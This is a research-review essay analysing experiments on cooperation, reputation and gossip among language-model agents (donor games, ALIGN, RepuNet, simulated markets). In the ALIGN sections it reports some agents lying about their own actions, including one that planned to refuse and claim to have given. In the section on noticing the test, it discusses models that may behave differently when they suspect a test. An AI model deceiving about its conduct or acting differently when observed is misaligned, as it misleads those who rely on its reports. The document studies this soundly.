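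In most trials the model saw its opponent's public score, between −5 and +5, and a short history that matched it. Half of these trials were public: the researchers told the model in the prompt that future opponents would see its choice. In the private half, they told it that its choice was anonymous and would leave no record. They compared two instruction-tuned models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, with three reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering: Qwen3-8B, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1, and Olmo 3 7B Think.

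Both groups cooperated more with opponents who had high reputation scores than with those who had low scores, by 53 percentage points for the reasoning models and 37 points for the instruction-tuned models. Being observed had a much smaller effect, raising cooperation by 12 points among the reasoning models and 4 points among the instruction-tuned models. With no information about the opponent's reputation, the reasoning models cooperated in 60% of trials and the instruction-tuned models in 20%. This gap may not carry over to other games, and reasoning models often free-ride in the public goods games discussed later.

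Self-interest explains little of this pattern. Defecting in a single round earns 5 points instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector, so a selfish player whom nobody is watching should defect whatever the opponent's reputation. A selfish player would cooperate only to protect its own reputation, yet the models responded far more to the opponent's reputation than to the effect on their own. They seem to have learned in training to treat reputable partners better. Models with this habit could supply the initial share of discriminators that the theory requires. However, including a reputation score in the prompt is also a strong hint that the model should use it, and five small models are too few to show how reasoning training generally affects behaviour.

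Both studies tested Llama 3.1 8B, and their results suggest that a model's judgments and actions can differ widely. In Pires and colleagues' stories, it condemned about 99% of refusals to help a bad recipient and virtually all refusals to help a good one. Yet in Jung and colleagues' trials without a reputation cue, Llama and Gemma, the two instruction-tuned models, together cooperated only 20% of the time. If both models played equally many of these trials, Llama cooperated in at most 40% of its own, even if Gemma never cooperated. The games differ, since a player in the prisoner's dilemma may defect for fear that the other will, whereas a donor faces no such risk. Still, many agents in a population may refuse to help even if all of them condemn refusals.

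A model's behavior also depends on how far ahead the prompt leads it to look. In 30-round games against scripted opponents, Jung and colleagues found that reasoning models often calculated the payoff from a single round and defected. After the researchers added a reminder that the best choice for one round might not bring the highest total, the difference between Qwen3-8B's cooperation with generous opponents and with exploitative ones grew from 53 to 80 points. The difference did not grow for Llama 3.1 8B.

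### Familiar games in disguise

In a textbook game, a model may repeat what it has read instead of responding to the payoffs. *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025) attributes models' consistent cooperation in traditional games to probable prior knowledge of those games. Researchers can test this explanation by changing the game's appearance while keeping its payoffs the same.

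Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, varied the name, action labels and payoffs of a 50-round prisoner's dilemma. Llama 3 70B, Qwen2.5 32B and Qwen2.5 72B cooperated in every round when the game had its usual name and labels. They still cooperated at least 89% of the time after the researchers removed the name and rescaled the payoffs. When the researchers also renamed the actions "Circle" and "Square", cooperation fell to 52%, 36% and 47%. In six randomly generated dilemmas with the same neutral labels, the three models cooperated between 0% and 39% of the time. They had apparently been responding to the word "cooperate" more than to the game. The smaller Llama 3 8B almost always defected in the named game, but cooperated about half the time when the researchers removed only the name.

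The researchers also measured which action each layer of Llama 3 8B favoured. The first three quarters of the layers leaned towards defecting. The later layers swung to a 95% preference for cooperating, which the final layer cut to 39%. This late swing disappeared with neutral labels. The base model already showed the swing, which suggests that the pull towards cooperation comes from pretraining and that later training only adjusts it.

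In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) asked twelve openly available models whether they could name the experiment behind a set of instructions. Their answers did not predict how they played, but other tests did show traces of memorised results. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs changed so that cooperating was always the better choice, Qwen3-32B cooperated for the first nine rounds and then defected in 32% of final rounds, although this could only lose it points. Two of the other nine models tested also defected in the last round without a reason to. A drop in cooperation at the end of a game is therefore weak evidence that an agent was calculating the value of its reputation.

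A bargaining game tested more cleanly whether models were relying on memory or calculating. One player offers a share of 100 points, and the other accepts or rejects it. Normally both get nothing after a rejection, but in Bin Tareaf's variant the responder got 40 points for rejecting, so it should have refused any offer below 40. Only a small version of DeepSeek R1, the one reasoning model in the group, set its threshold at 40. Qwen3-32B rejected offers up to 30 and accepted 33 and 37, which matches the threshold usually reported for people in the ordinary game.

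Even trivial features of a prompt can change the result. Listing the same two actions in the opposite order lowered Qwen3-14B's cooperation by 58 percentage points and Llama 3.1 8B's by 40. Only 8 of 71 comparisons that altered the presentation shifted behaviour significantly, compared with 56 of 111 that altered what the prompt told the agents. Still, an experimenter who uses only one layout cannot know whether that layout is affecting the result.

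### Noticing the test

A model may also infer that it is in an experiment without recognising the game, since few real tasks involve anonymous partners, fixed rounds and points. It might then give the answer a researcher seems to want, or the textbook answer. Bin Tareaf's question about the name of the experiment would not detect this.

The problem is most serious when a design depends on the model believing the prompt. In their private trials, Jung and colleagues told the models that nobody would record their choice, although the experiment did record it. A model that doubted this promise would behave much the same in public and in private. The small effect of observation could therefore mean that the models care little about their reputation, or that they never believed they were unobserved. The effect of the opponent's score is easier to interpret, because a general suspicion of being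 tested would apply equally to opponents with high and low scores.

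## The donor game played across generations

Vallinder and Hughes's donor game combines reputation, imitation and selection in one experiment. Vallinder and Hughes gave the agents no rule for judging one another. They wanted to see whether the agents would reward generosity anyway, and whether the habit would grow as new agents learned from successful predecessors. They tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4o. Newer models have since replaced all three.

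### How a generation works

Each generation has twelve agents and plays twelve rounds. In each round, six agents give and six receive, and each donor sees a short record of past gifts. In round 4, for example, a donor paired with agent A learns what share of its wealth A gave to B in round 3, what share B gave to C in round 2, and what share C gave to D in round 1. The donor does not see A's other gifts. Vallinder and Hughes kept the record this short because the models they tried could not use a fuller one. They considered it the least information that would still let a donor tell a justified refusal from an unjustified one.

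Agents that receive in the last round finish richer than those that give, whatever their strategies. The researchers therefore run each generation's game twice, so that every agent receives in the last round once, and rank the agents by their average score. Six new agents then replace the bottom half. They get the survivors' strategies with the instruction "Modify this advice to create your own strategy", and every agent starts again with 10 units. Each run lasts ten generations, and the researchers ran each model five times.

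The model's weights, the numbers set during training, stay the same throughout a run. Only text passes from one generation to the next, so selection acts on a dozen sentences. Any ability the agents have to read a record and respond to it is present from the start, and only how they decide to use it can change across generations.

Vallinder and Hughes write that no agent ever faces a former partner, but this cannot be literally true, because an agent in a group of twelve has only eleven possible partners for twelve rounds. Since the roles alternate strictly, it can meet only the six agents who give when it receives. Pairs must therefore have met again, perhaps with each agent giving once. This probably made little difference, because a donor's prompt contains no history of its own dealings. A donor could reciprocate directly only if the recipient's latest gift happened to have gone to it.

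### How small differences in giving compound

Donors give a share of their current wealth and the recipient gets twice what the donor gives, so wealth compounds. Suppose every donor gives away everything. After the first round, the donors have nothing and the recipients have 10 + 20 = 30 units each. They give away all 30 in the second round, their partners receive 60, and the amount doubles in each later round. After twelve rounds, half of the agents hold 30 × 2¹¹ = 61,440 units each and the other half hold nothing, an average of 30,720.

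If everyone gives half instead, the first donors keep 5 and their recipients rise to 20. Those recipients then give 10, which leaves them with 10 and raises their partners to 25. After twelve rounds half of the agents have about 577 units and the others about 211, an average of only 394. In general, if donors hold d, recipients hold r and every donor gives a share f, the next round's donors hold r + 2fd and the next round's recipients hold (1 − f)d. Repeating this step twelve times gives the following averages:

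| Share given by every donor | Average final units |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10 |
| 20% | 37 |
| 44% | 238 |
| 50% | 394 |
| 54% | 554 |
| 75% | 3,483 |
| 80% | 5,413 |
| 100% | 30,720 |

Raising every gift from 44% to 54% more than doubles the final average, and raising it from 50% to 75% multiplies the average by nearly nine. Vallinder and Hughes plot final resources, so modest differences in generosity look very large in their plots, and one or two successful runs can dominate a five-run average.

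### What the three models did

Only the Claude populations grew richer over the generations on average. In a 2025 conference abstract, Vallinder and Hughes plot the individual runs on scales that reach 6,000 units for Claude, 600 for Gemini and 40 for GPT-4o. In *Claude Cooperates! Exploring Cultural Evolution in LLM Societies*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with the two researchers, the host put Claude's final scores at 3,000 to 5,000 and Gemini's at a couple of hundred. The models differed much less in generosity than in scores. If all agents gave the same share of their resources throughout, Claude's scores would correspond to gifts of about 73–79%, Gemini's to a little over 40%, and GPT-4o's to 20% or less.

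Runs of the same model also differed. All five GPT-4o populations became less cooperative, though their cooperation was already low. Several Gemini populations became more cooperative for a few generations, then sharply less so. Claude's cooperation rose sharply in three runs but not in two, so Vallinder and Hughes overstate the result when they call its growth "reliable".

In the two Claude runs that failed, agents in the first generation gave an average of 44% and 47%. In the three that succeeded, they gave 50%, 53% and 54%. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a population is bound to end in mutual defection if initial cooperation is below some threshold. These results are consistent with a threshold, but even if first-generation giving had no effect, there would be a one in ten chance that the two runs with the lowest initial giving were the two that failed. Vallinder and Hughes ran ten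 more Claude populations with the same settings but report first-generation figures only for the original five.

Even if the threshold is real, it does not show that the model's initial disposition decided the outcome. The percentages are averages over all twelve rounds of the first generation, during which the agents were reacting to one another. A population might average 44% because its agents started out cautious, or because a few stingy agents led the others to cut their gifts. Looking only at the opening gifts would distinguish these cases.

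### What the strategies reward

Vallinder and Hughes print strategies from randomly chosen agents in the first and tenth generations. The first-generation Claude agent starts by giving 40% of its resources. After that it gives the average of the three shares in the record, but never less than 10% or more than 70%. The tenth-generation agent starts at 62%. It then takes a weighted average, with 76% of the weight on the recipient's own last gift, and adds 19 percentage points, up to a maximum of 89%. If the recipient gave less than 24%, the agent reduces its gift, to as little as 25%.

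The difference changes whether a donor gains by being generous. The example below assumes that the donor and its next partner each hold 100 units and that the record shows the usual gift for everyone else.

*Example: under the first-generation strategy, an agent that refuses to give keeps 40 units. Its next partner averages 0%, 40% and 40% and gives it 27% instead of 40%. Because gifts double, the refuser loses about 27 units and comes out ahead.*
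*Under the tenth-generation strategy, a refuser keeps 62 units, but its next partner gives 25% instead of 81%. It loses 112 units and would have done better to give.*

The next partner will usually be somewhat richer than the donor because it has just received a gift, but under the early strategy the difference is so small that an agent still gains by refusing to give. A recipient's own conduct makes up only a third of its reputation under that strategy, so free riders benefit from the good records of others. Once a population has moved to the later strategy, even a selfish agent has a reason to be generous. If these two agents are typical, the Claude populations developed a working reputation system over ten generations, whatever the cause.

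Under the stable norms that theorists have identified, shortchanging a generous partner is worse than shortchanging a stingy one. Claude's formula ranks them the other way round, because it adds the partner's generosity to the recipient's own. Suppose A gave 30% to B, and the oldest gift in the record was 50%. If B had given 80%, A receives about 60%. If B had given only 10%, A receives about 46%. In the interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Hughes described preliminary tests that fit this reading, in which Claude agents seemed to punish a donor equally whether it had withheld from a defector or from a cooperator. Such a population uses something close to image scoring, so unconditional helpers can slowly spread through it, followed by defectors.

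The GPT-4o strategies show how a population can get stuck in defection even when every agent is willing to cooperate. The first-generation agent starts by giving 20% of its wealth. It then gives 10 percentage points more to recipients that gave over half of their wealth, and 10 points less to the rest. If every agent starts at 20%, nobody qualifies for the increase, and gifts drop to 10% in the second round. The tenth-generation agent starts at 6% and raises its gift only if somebody in the record gave more than 50%. It caps its own gifts at 42%, so in a population of such agents, nobody can trigger the increase. Gemini's strategies seldom contain numbers. They refer to a "moderate" donation, so each agent must decide the amount again in every round.

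All three models' strategies grew longer, Claude's most of all, but some of the added clauses had no effect. One Claude agent planned to give more in the last 14% of rounds, although agents did not know how many rounds there would be. Another planned a change after round 15 of a game that ended at round 12. Selection cannot have favoured these clauses, since they never took effect. They probably accumulated because a model tends to add to advice when it has to modify it.

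### Punishment, shorter records and other multipliers

In a second version of the game, a donor could instead spend x units to remove 2x from the recipient. Each punishment destroys 3x units in total, as much as three gifts of x create. In laboratory experiments, people cooperated more when they could punish free riders in this way.

Claude's scores rose somewhat in this version, and more of its runs succeeded. Gemini's scores fell sharply and GPT-4o's hardly changed. Claude agents punished in 0.06% of encounters, Gemini agents in 14.29% and GPT-4o agents in 1.65%. Five runs contain about 7,200 encounters if both games of each generation count, so Claude agents punished about four times and Gemini agents about a thousand times. Frequent punishment easily explains Gemini's losses. But four punishments cannot have kept five populations cooperative over ten generations, so Claude's improvement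 must have another cause. The threat of punishment may have been enough, or the runs may have started better by chance. The prompt also now included a warning that others might punish, and that wording could make a model more generous even if nobody acted on it.

Shortening the record to the recipient's last gift reduced Claude's gains and eliminated Gemini's, which were already modest. The longer record might have helped by allowing more complex norms, or only by showing donors what others usually give. The second explanation seems more likely, because Claude's printed strategies average the figures in the record.

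Changing the multiplier from 2 to 1.5 or 3 made no qualitative difference. Claude's cooperation still grew, Gemini's changed little and GPT-4o's declined, even though full cooperation would yield an average of about 1,080 units at a multiplier of 1.5 and more than 3.5 million at 3. GPT-4o's agents became stingier even when each unit given was worth three to the recipient, which suggests they were cautious out of habit rather than weighing costs against benefits. Claude's result is harder to interpret, because a calculating agent and a habitually generous one would both have kept giving. Its later strategy returns 76% of any increase in a recipient's last gift, so between equally rich agents, giving one extra unit brings back 1.5 × 0.76 = 1.14 units even at the lowest multiplier.

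### Three explanations for the rise

Vallinder and Hughes consider three reasons why Claude's cooperation grew while the other models' did not. One is that Claude agents start out more generous. In each model's best run they did, but only slightly more so than Gemini agents. A generous start can explain why a population is rich, but not why it becomes more generous from one generation to the next, since every agent starts each generation with 10 units.

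Informal trials with GPT-4o support this objection. Vallinder told The Cognitive Revolution that when he gave every agent the same personality profile, chosen to favour cooperation, the agents cooperated far more, but their cooperation still did not increase over the generations. He did not run these trials systematically, so they are only a hint that a prompt can make agents generous at the start without making their cooperation grow.

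The second possible explanation is selection. Claude agents may punish free riders effectively enough that generous agents finish richer than stingy ones and pass on their strategies. However, agents compete with members of their own group. A gift makes the group richer, but it also makes the giver poorer and a rival richer, so selection favours generosity only if later partners reward it. In six generations of the best Claude run, the survivors had been more generous than the agents they outlasted. This happened in two generations of the best GPT-4o run. Vallinder and Hughes call the effect quite weak, and the Claude result could be chance, since a fair coin comes up heads at least six times in ten tosses 38% of the time.

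The remaining explanation is mutation bias, a bias in how each model rewrites strategies. In the same runs, new Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, and new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. The average gift rose by 4.35% per generation for Claude and by 1.23% for Gemini, and fell by 1.65% for GPT-4o. These figures are consistent with mutation bias but do not establish it, because how much an agent gives depends on its partners' records as well as its strategy. A newcomer may give more only because it has joined a more generous group. Vallinder and Hughes propose testing new strategies against a fixed set of opponents, which would remove this effect.

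A small bias in newcomers' strategies is enough to make giving grow steadily. Suppose that agents initially give 50% on average and that survival is random, so generosity gives no agent an advantage. Each newcomer reads the survivors' advice and writes a strategy that closes one fifth of the gap between the survivors' average and 80%. Half of the agents are newcomers, so the population closes one tenth of the gap in each generation. By the tenth generation, the average gift is 68%, and the average final score has risen from 394 to nearly 1,900.

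If cooperation grows through mutation bias, it reflects prosociality inherited from the model that takes several generations to appear. To an observer, this would look like social learning, although the population would only be moving towards what the model tends to write.

### What happens without selection

A result from cognitive science gives good reason to expect some such bias. It concerns chains of learners in which each learns only from the previous learner's output. If all the learners reason by Bayes' rule from the same prior expectations, the chain eventually produces samples from those expectations, wherever it began. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) applies this result to language models. A donor game without selection is close to such a chain, so its late strategies would reflect what the model is inclined to write about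 sharing.

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, observed this kind of drift in ordinary prose. They had models rewrite a text fifty times, each time working from the previous version, and measured its toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length. Small changes accumulated, and texts with different starting points often moved towards similar values. This convergence was stronger when the instruction was open-ended, such as taking inspiration from the text, than when the model had to paraphrase it. Vallinder and Hughes's instruction to modify the survivors' advice is also fairly open-ended. Perez and colleagues also found that fine-tuning, or further training of a finished model, could change where the texts ended up. Two models trained differently might therefore change inherited strategies in opposite directions.

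Newer models show a related tendency when they rewrite computer code. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) had models mutate small programs 300 times in a row and accepted every valid result, so that no program had an advantage. Their main experiment used Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite with fifty wordings of the instruction and three starting programs. In 87% of the chains, more than 93% of the mutations returned to a program structure that had already appeared. A conventional method that replaces random parts of a program did not converge in a comparable way. A population of agents may therefore settle on similar strategies even if those strategies were not the most successful. Gurkan and colleagues point out that in studies that include selection, it is hard to tell whether the similarity comes from selection or from the models' tendency to repeat earlier structures.

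The simulated market of Pilgrim and colleagues, published in October 2026, does separate them. Each population has twenty agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their system prompts. In every round, each agent multiplies and subtracts five-digit numbers. It starts with 1,000 units of currency, earns 100 for any answer and pays a fine of 500 for a wrong one, so it breaks even at 80% accuracy. At the initial accuracy of 37%, an agent loses an average of 215 units per round and goes bankrupt in about five rounds. Its replacement gets a reworded version of the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors.

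These agents have no information about how the market pays, no feedback and no memory. The model that rewords the prompts has no information about the market either, and is instructed only to introduce variation. Neither can therefore work out what would succeed and aim for it. In the donor game, by contrast, newcomers are given the rules and can see how well each strategy scored.

The neutral condition, in which removals and copying were random, ended at 67% accuracy, compared with 94% in the market. The 27-point difference is statistically significant (p = 0.041). The neutral populations also had more rewriting, with two replacements per round compared with an average of 0.74 in the market. If rewriting itself improves accuracy, the neutral populations had more opportunity to benefit from it, and the 27-point difference may understate the effect of selection.

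Pilgrim and colleagues also measured answer length in tokens (words or pieces of words). Answers grew from 312 to 443 tokens in the market and from 310 to 383 in the neutral condition. The difference in final length was not significant, so the researchers do not attribute the longer answers to selection. Without the neutral runs, they would have had no reason to treat the two traits differently.

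A second market, which charged one unit per token and did not fine wrong answers, gives even clearer evidence of selection. Average answer length fell from 309 to 160 tokens and accuracy from 37% to 10%, because agents that wrote less also calculated less carefully. Without selection, the prompts had drifted towards longer and more accurate answers, so selection must have overcome any bias in the rewording. In eight of the ten runs, all the final agents descended from a single founder, which never happened in the neutral condition.

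A similar control for the donor game would have to choose survivors at random and also hide their scores or shuffle the scores among the strategies. The prompt describes the survivors as the best-performing half and lists their scores, so a newcomer could otherwise copy the most successful strategy. Comparing true with shuffled scores would also show whether newcomers learn from what worked or become more generous regardless. To match Pilgrim and colleagues' second market, an experimenter could keep the poorest agents in each generation. If Claude's donations still rose, selection for wealth could not be the explanation.

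### Limits of the experiment and the missing rerun

Because every population ran on a single model, the main results do not show whether Claude's cooperation would survive among less generous agents. Vallinder told The Cognitive Revolution about one trial with mixed populations. The first generation had four agents of each model, and each later group of newcomers had two of each. The scores were only slightly higher than those of GPT-4o alone and declined a little over time. Vallinder attributes this to GPT-4o's agents first exploiting the generous ones, which then learned to give less. If that is right, whether a model keeps cooperating can depend on the other agents in its population. A single trial is weak evidence, but it suggests that Claude's high scores depended on Claude agents meeting only each other.

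Vallinder and Hughes also used essentially one set of prompts, and they acknowledge that other wordings might affect the models differently. In Vallinder's informal trials, direct instructions to cooperate worked on all the models, but milder reminders, such as that others would repay cooperation, had surprisingly little effect on GPT-4o. The original prompt is not neutral, because it states that the best-performing half will survive. This might lead one model to compete with its neighbours and another to look for a strategy that everyone could follow.

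Another objection is that, as Zhu and colleagues point out, the experimenters gave agents centralised access to other agents' interactions. The program reported every gift accurately and at no cost, and no agent could lie about it. The experiment therefore tests whether agents use reliable reputations, but not whether they could produce them. The fixed length of the game is a less serious problem, since the agents did not know which round was the last. The Claude agent that planned to give more near the end would have done the opposite of what backward induction implies.

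As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a rerun of this game with current models, although the code is public and a complete run cost only $10.21 with Claude, $6.90 with GPT-4o and $0.09 with Gemini. Researchers have instead tested newer models in other games. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, used a repeated prisoner's dilemma and found that an OpenAI model was the most cooperative of four, whereas GPT-4o had come last in the donor game. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) reports that large groups became mostly selfish in three other dilemmas when agents imitated successful peers.

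The outcome of a rerun is hard to predict. Recent models consistently defect in the single-round dilemmas of *CoopEval*, and if agents give nothing in the first round of a donor game, there is no generosity for others to reward. But a model that reasons about later rounds may decide to give for selfish reasons. In one of Zhu and colleagues' repeated games, a reasoning version of DeepSeek V3.1 cooperated after working out that defecting would gain it 1 unit immediately but lose it up to 5 in each later round when it was a recipient. A population of such agents might start out giving without inheriting any generosity.

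## Experiments that add gossip and reputation systems

Vallinder and Hughes shortened their agents' record of past gifts but never removed it, so their donor game cannot show how much the agents would give to strangers. Other researchers have run games with and without a way to learn about strangers, keeping the model and the payoffs the same. If agents cooperate only when they can learn about strangers, a general inclination to be generous cannot explain their behaviour.

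### How agents gossip in ALIGN

Zhu and colleagues' theory implies that gossip can sustain cooperation, and they tested this with a system called ALIGN (Agentic Linguistic Gossip Network). Nine agents play a version of the donor game in which the donor either pays 1 unit to give the recipient 5 or does nothing. Only the recipient sees the choice. The recipient then picks one of five tones (praising, neutral, mocking, complaint or criticism) and writes a short public message about the donor. Before deciding whether to give, each later donor reads the full log of messages and its own notes on earlier rounds. Messages cost nothing, and recipients can lie.

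Each run has 36 rounds, one for each possible pair of agents. Each agent therefore chooses four times whether to give and never has a chance to repay anyone directly.

The prompt tells agents that they are rational and care only about their own expected payoff. It also says that the game continues indefinitely and sets the discount factor at 0.99, so future rewards are worth almost as much as immediate ones. In the comparison condition, the recipient writes nothing and the prompt tells the donor that nobody else will observe its action, so in theory a selfish donor should always refuse.

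### Giving with and without gossip

Zhu and colleagues tested eight models from 2024 and 2025, which newer ones have since replaced. Each population consisted of copies of one model, and the researchers ran each condition five times. The table shows how often donors gave. In the last three columns, agents could gossip, but the researchers either lowered the discount factor, γ, or announced when the game would end.

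| Model | Type, according to Zhu and colleagues | No gossip | Gossip | Gossip, γ = 0.5 | Gossip, γ = 0.1 | Gossip, known last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | Chat | 36% | 99% | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | Chat | 0% | 94% | 90% | 27% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Chat | 0% | 94% | 1% | 24% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Chat | 8% | 60% | 62% | 50% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | Reasoning | 0% | 100% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
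| o4-mini | Reasoning | 0% | 98% | 97% | 1% | 2% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | Reasoning | 0% | 73% | 65% | 52% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | Reasoning | 0% | 69% | 36% | 4% | 0% |

All eight models gave more often with gossip. Without it, six never gave to strangers when the prompt told them to maximise their own payoff, despite any kindness they had learned in training.

Yet the cooperation did not always need much interaction. DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner agents gave in all 180 of their choices (nine agents making four choices each in five runs), including the first choice of each run, before anyone had written a message. Since nobody refused, no agent saw others criticise or punish a refusal. The agents must have started out expecting others to reward a good reputation, and that expectation can only have come from the prompt or from training. Universal defection is also an equilibrium of this game,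 and nothing that happened during the runs steered the agents away from it.

Interaction probably mattered more for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Its average of 60% has a standard error of 22 points, close to the largest possible with five runs, so some populations must have cooperated almost completely and others hardly at all. Zhu and colleagues set the models to always give their most likely answer, so the populations probably diverged because agents met in a different order and read different early messages.

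Adding gossip also changes the prompt, which now tells donors that the recipient will publish a permanent message visible to all future agents. Some agents may have responded to this notice rather than to the messages in the log. An experimenter could test this by keeping the notice but shuffling the names in the messages.

The effect also appeared in a simulated market in which six sellers chose the quality of their goods and six buyers posted reviews. With DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner, reviews raised the share of high-quality goods from 11% to 99%. Customised goods, which were more expensive, rose from 8% to 95% of purchases. Sellers running on o4-mini offered high quality 82% of the time even without reviews. Reviews hardly changed this, but they made buyers more likely to order customised goods.

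### Do reasoning models follow incentives?

With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 5, cooperation can be worthwhile only if the discount factor is at least 1 / 5 = 0.2.

*Example: at γ = 0.5, continuing to cooperate is worth (2.5 − 1) / (1 − 0.25) = 2 units to a donor, while refusing is worth 0.*
*At γ = 0.1 it is worth (0.5 − 1) / (1 − 0.01), or about −0.5, so a selfish donor refuses.*

DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner and o4-mini came close to this prediction. Both gave at most 1% of the time at 0.1 and at least 80% of the time at 0.5. In one justification at 0.5, DeepSeek put the value of cooperating at about 2, matching the formula. Both models also almost never gave when they knew which round was the last. GPT-4o Mini gave at least 96% of the time in every condition with gossip.

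Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning models cooperate when it benefits them, whereas some chat models cooperate regardless. This would help explain why reasoning models often free-ride in the public goods games discussed later. But the evidence better supports a claim about individual models than about the two types. The cleanest comparison is between DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat and Reasoner, which are the same model with extended reasoning switched off or on. Like Reasoner, Chat refused every time when there was no gossip or when the last round was known. It also gave less when future rewards lost value, though it still gave 27% of the time at a discount factor of 0.1. The model therefore largely followed incentives already, and extended reasoning made it follow them more strictly.

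The reasoning group also has an exception: Kimi-K2-Instruct still gave 52% of the time at 0.1. That model and Qwen3-235B-Instruct may not be reasoning models. Developers usually use "Instruct" for versions that answer without extended reasoning, and *CoopEval* classifies a smaller Instruct model from the Qwen3 family as non-reasoning. If both are misclassified, the claim about reasoning models rests on two other models.

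Zhu and colleagues also ran a prisoner's dilemma in which five agents changed partners every round. When GPT-4o Mini knew which round was last, it cooperated 23% of the time without gossip and 84% with it. Cooperating was unprofitable in both cases, so incentives cannot explain the increase. The model may have treated the prospect of a public comment as a cue to behave well, a habit it would have learned in training.

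The prompts in the main runs also explained how to check whether a strategy is an equilibrium. When the researchers removed this advice, DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner and o4-mini gave every time without it. Among the other models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's giving rate rose from 60% to 91%, and Llama 4 Maverick's fell from 94% to 58%.

### Intruders and false reports

To test whether defectors could exploit a gossiping population, Zhu and colleagues added an agent that always refused to give and never wrote messages. The others gave to it less and less as reports of its refusals accumulated. But only recipients write messages, so a donor that refused this silent agent got no bad report. The test therefore left out the problem that undermines image scoring, in which donors lose reputation for refusing defectors, and it does not show whether the agents would excuse a justified refusal.

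In a harder test, two intruders always defected, praised each other and falsely accused everyone else. With most models, the regular agents still earned more on average than the intruders. Zhu and colleagues report that capable agents compared the messages with their own experience and discounted the false accusations.

Ordinary agents also wrote false reports. A Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite agent that had received nothing praised the donor for cooperating. A Qwen3-235B-Instruct agent that had received a gift said the donor had defected and advised others not to help it. In theory, neither agent had anything to gain by lying.

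Some models gave much less often when donors could also publish their own account of what they had done. Giving fell from 94% to 15% for Llama 4 Maverick, from 73% to 22% for Kimi-K2-Instruct and from 69% to zero for Qwen3-235B-Instruct. DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner still gave every time and always told the truth, and o4-mini gave 94% of the time. Llama's reports were truthful only 15% of the time, which suggests that it claimed to have given whether or not it had. One Qwen agent reasoned that nobody had a reputation in the first round, so it could refuse and claim to have given, even though it expected the recipient to contradict it. Zhu and colleagues call ALIGN robust to dishonesty, but these results suggest that it is robust only with some models.

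### Replacing language with signals

Zhu and colleagues also replaced the messages with a single digit, 1 or 0. When the prompt explained that 1 was a positive signal and 0 a warning, o4-mini donated 99% of the time, about as often as with full gossip. Without the explanation, it donated only 20% of the time. One o4-mini donor refused on the grounds that signals with no agreed meaning could not enforce reciprocity.

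The researchers conclude that binary signals cannot fully replace language, because four models gave less with explained signals than with gossip. The drops range from 13 points for Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 33 points for Qwen3-235B-Instruct. But with only five runs per condition, chance could account for any of these drops. There is much clearer evidence that the agents need to agree on what a signal means.

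The agents get this agreement from ordinary language, because the models learned in training what praise and criticism imply. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the cooperation may partly rely on assumptions about reputation, punishment and politeness that the models absorbed from pretraining text. Their experiments show that agents told to pursue only their own interest can sustain indirect reciprocity when researchers provide a public log and require every recipient to report.

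A stricter test of emergence would make agents develop their own code from symbols that, unlike the digits 1 and 0, have no prior meaning. In one example from the condition without an explanation, an o4-mini recipient sent 0 after a refusal and assumed others would understand it as a warning.

### RepuNet and the choice of partners

In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (multi-agent systems), Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) let agents choose their partners as well as judge them. Their system, RepuNet, has twenty agents running on GPT-4o mini. After each encounter, an agent describes its partner's reputation in words and scores it between −1 and 1. It also updates its view of its own reputation and decides whether to keep the partner as a contact for future games. If it chooses to gossip, it picks one listener, which rates how credible the gossip is before using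 it.

The agents faced three situations: a prisoner's dilemma, a voluntary programme to save energy, and an investment game in which a trustee could break a promise to share the returns. The table shows average cooperation in the last five rounds across five runs.

| Condition | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy programme | Investment game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full RepuNet | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputations without gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
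| Gossip without reputations | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Cooperation in RepuNet clearly depended on agents keeping track of reputations, but gossip added only two to four points. Without gossip, an agent can judge others only by its own dealings with them. Most of RepuNet's effect may therefore come from direct reciprocity, avoidance of bad partners, or each agent's attention to its own reputation. This makes RepuNet weaker evidence for indirect reciprocity than ALIGN, in which no two agents meet twice.

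Zhu and colleagues object that RepuNet starts with altruistic agents. In the prisoner's dilemma, the prompts describe ten of the twenty agents as altruistic and cooperative and the other ten as self-interested. The altruists alone cannot explain the result, because cooperation fell to 9% without RepuNet. Even if every altruist always cooperated, the self-interested agents must have cooperated 86% of the time for the average to reach 93%, assuming that it counts all agents equally. If it counts only the games played, isolating selfish agents would also raise it. The objection is stronger when applied to how cooperation starts. In theory, reputation needs enough cooperators at the start, and here the experimenters wrote them into the prompts.

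About 90% of the gossip in the energy programme was positive, which Ren and colleagues contrast with human gossip. This may be weak evidence about the model's preferences, because most agents took part in the programme and there was little bad behaviour to report.

In a prisoner's dilemma without reputation or gossip, GPT-4o mini cooperated 9% of the time in Ren and colleagues' experiment and 91% of the time in Zhu and colleagues' endless version. The experiments used different payoffs and prompts, and Ren and colleagues' agents could meet former partners again and retaliate. Because the level of cooperation depends so much on the setup, it is less informative than the change that reputation produces within an experiment.

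### Reputation compared with other mechanisms

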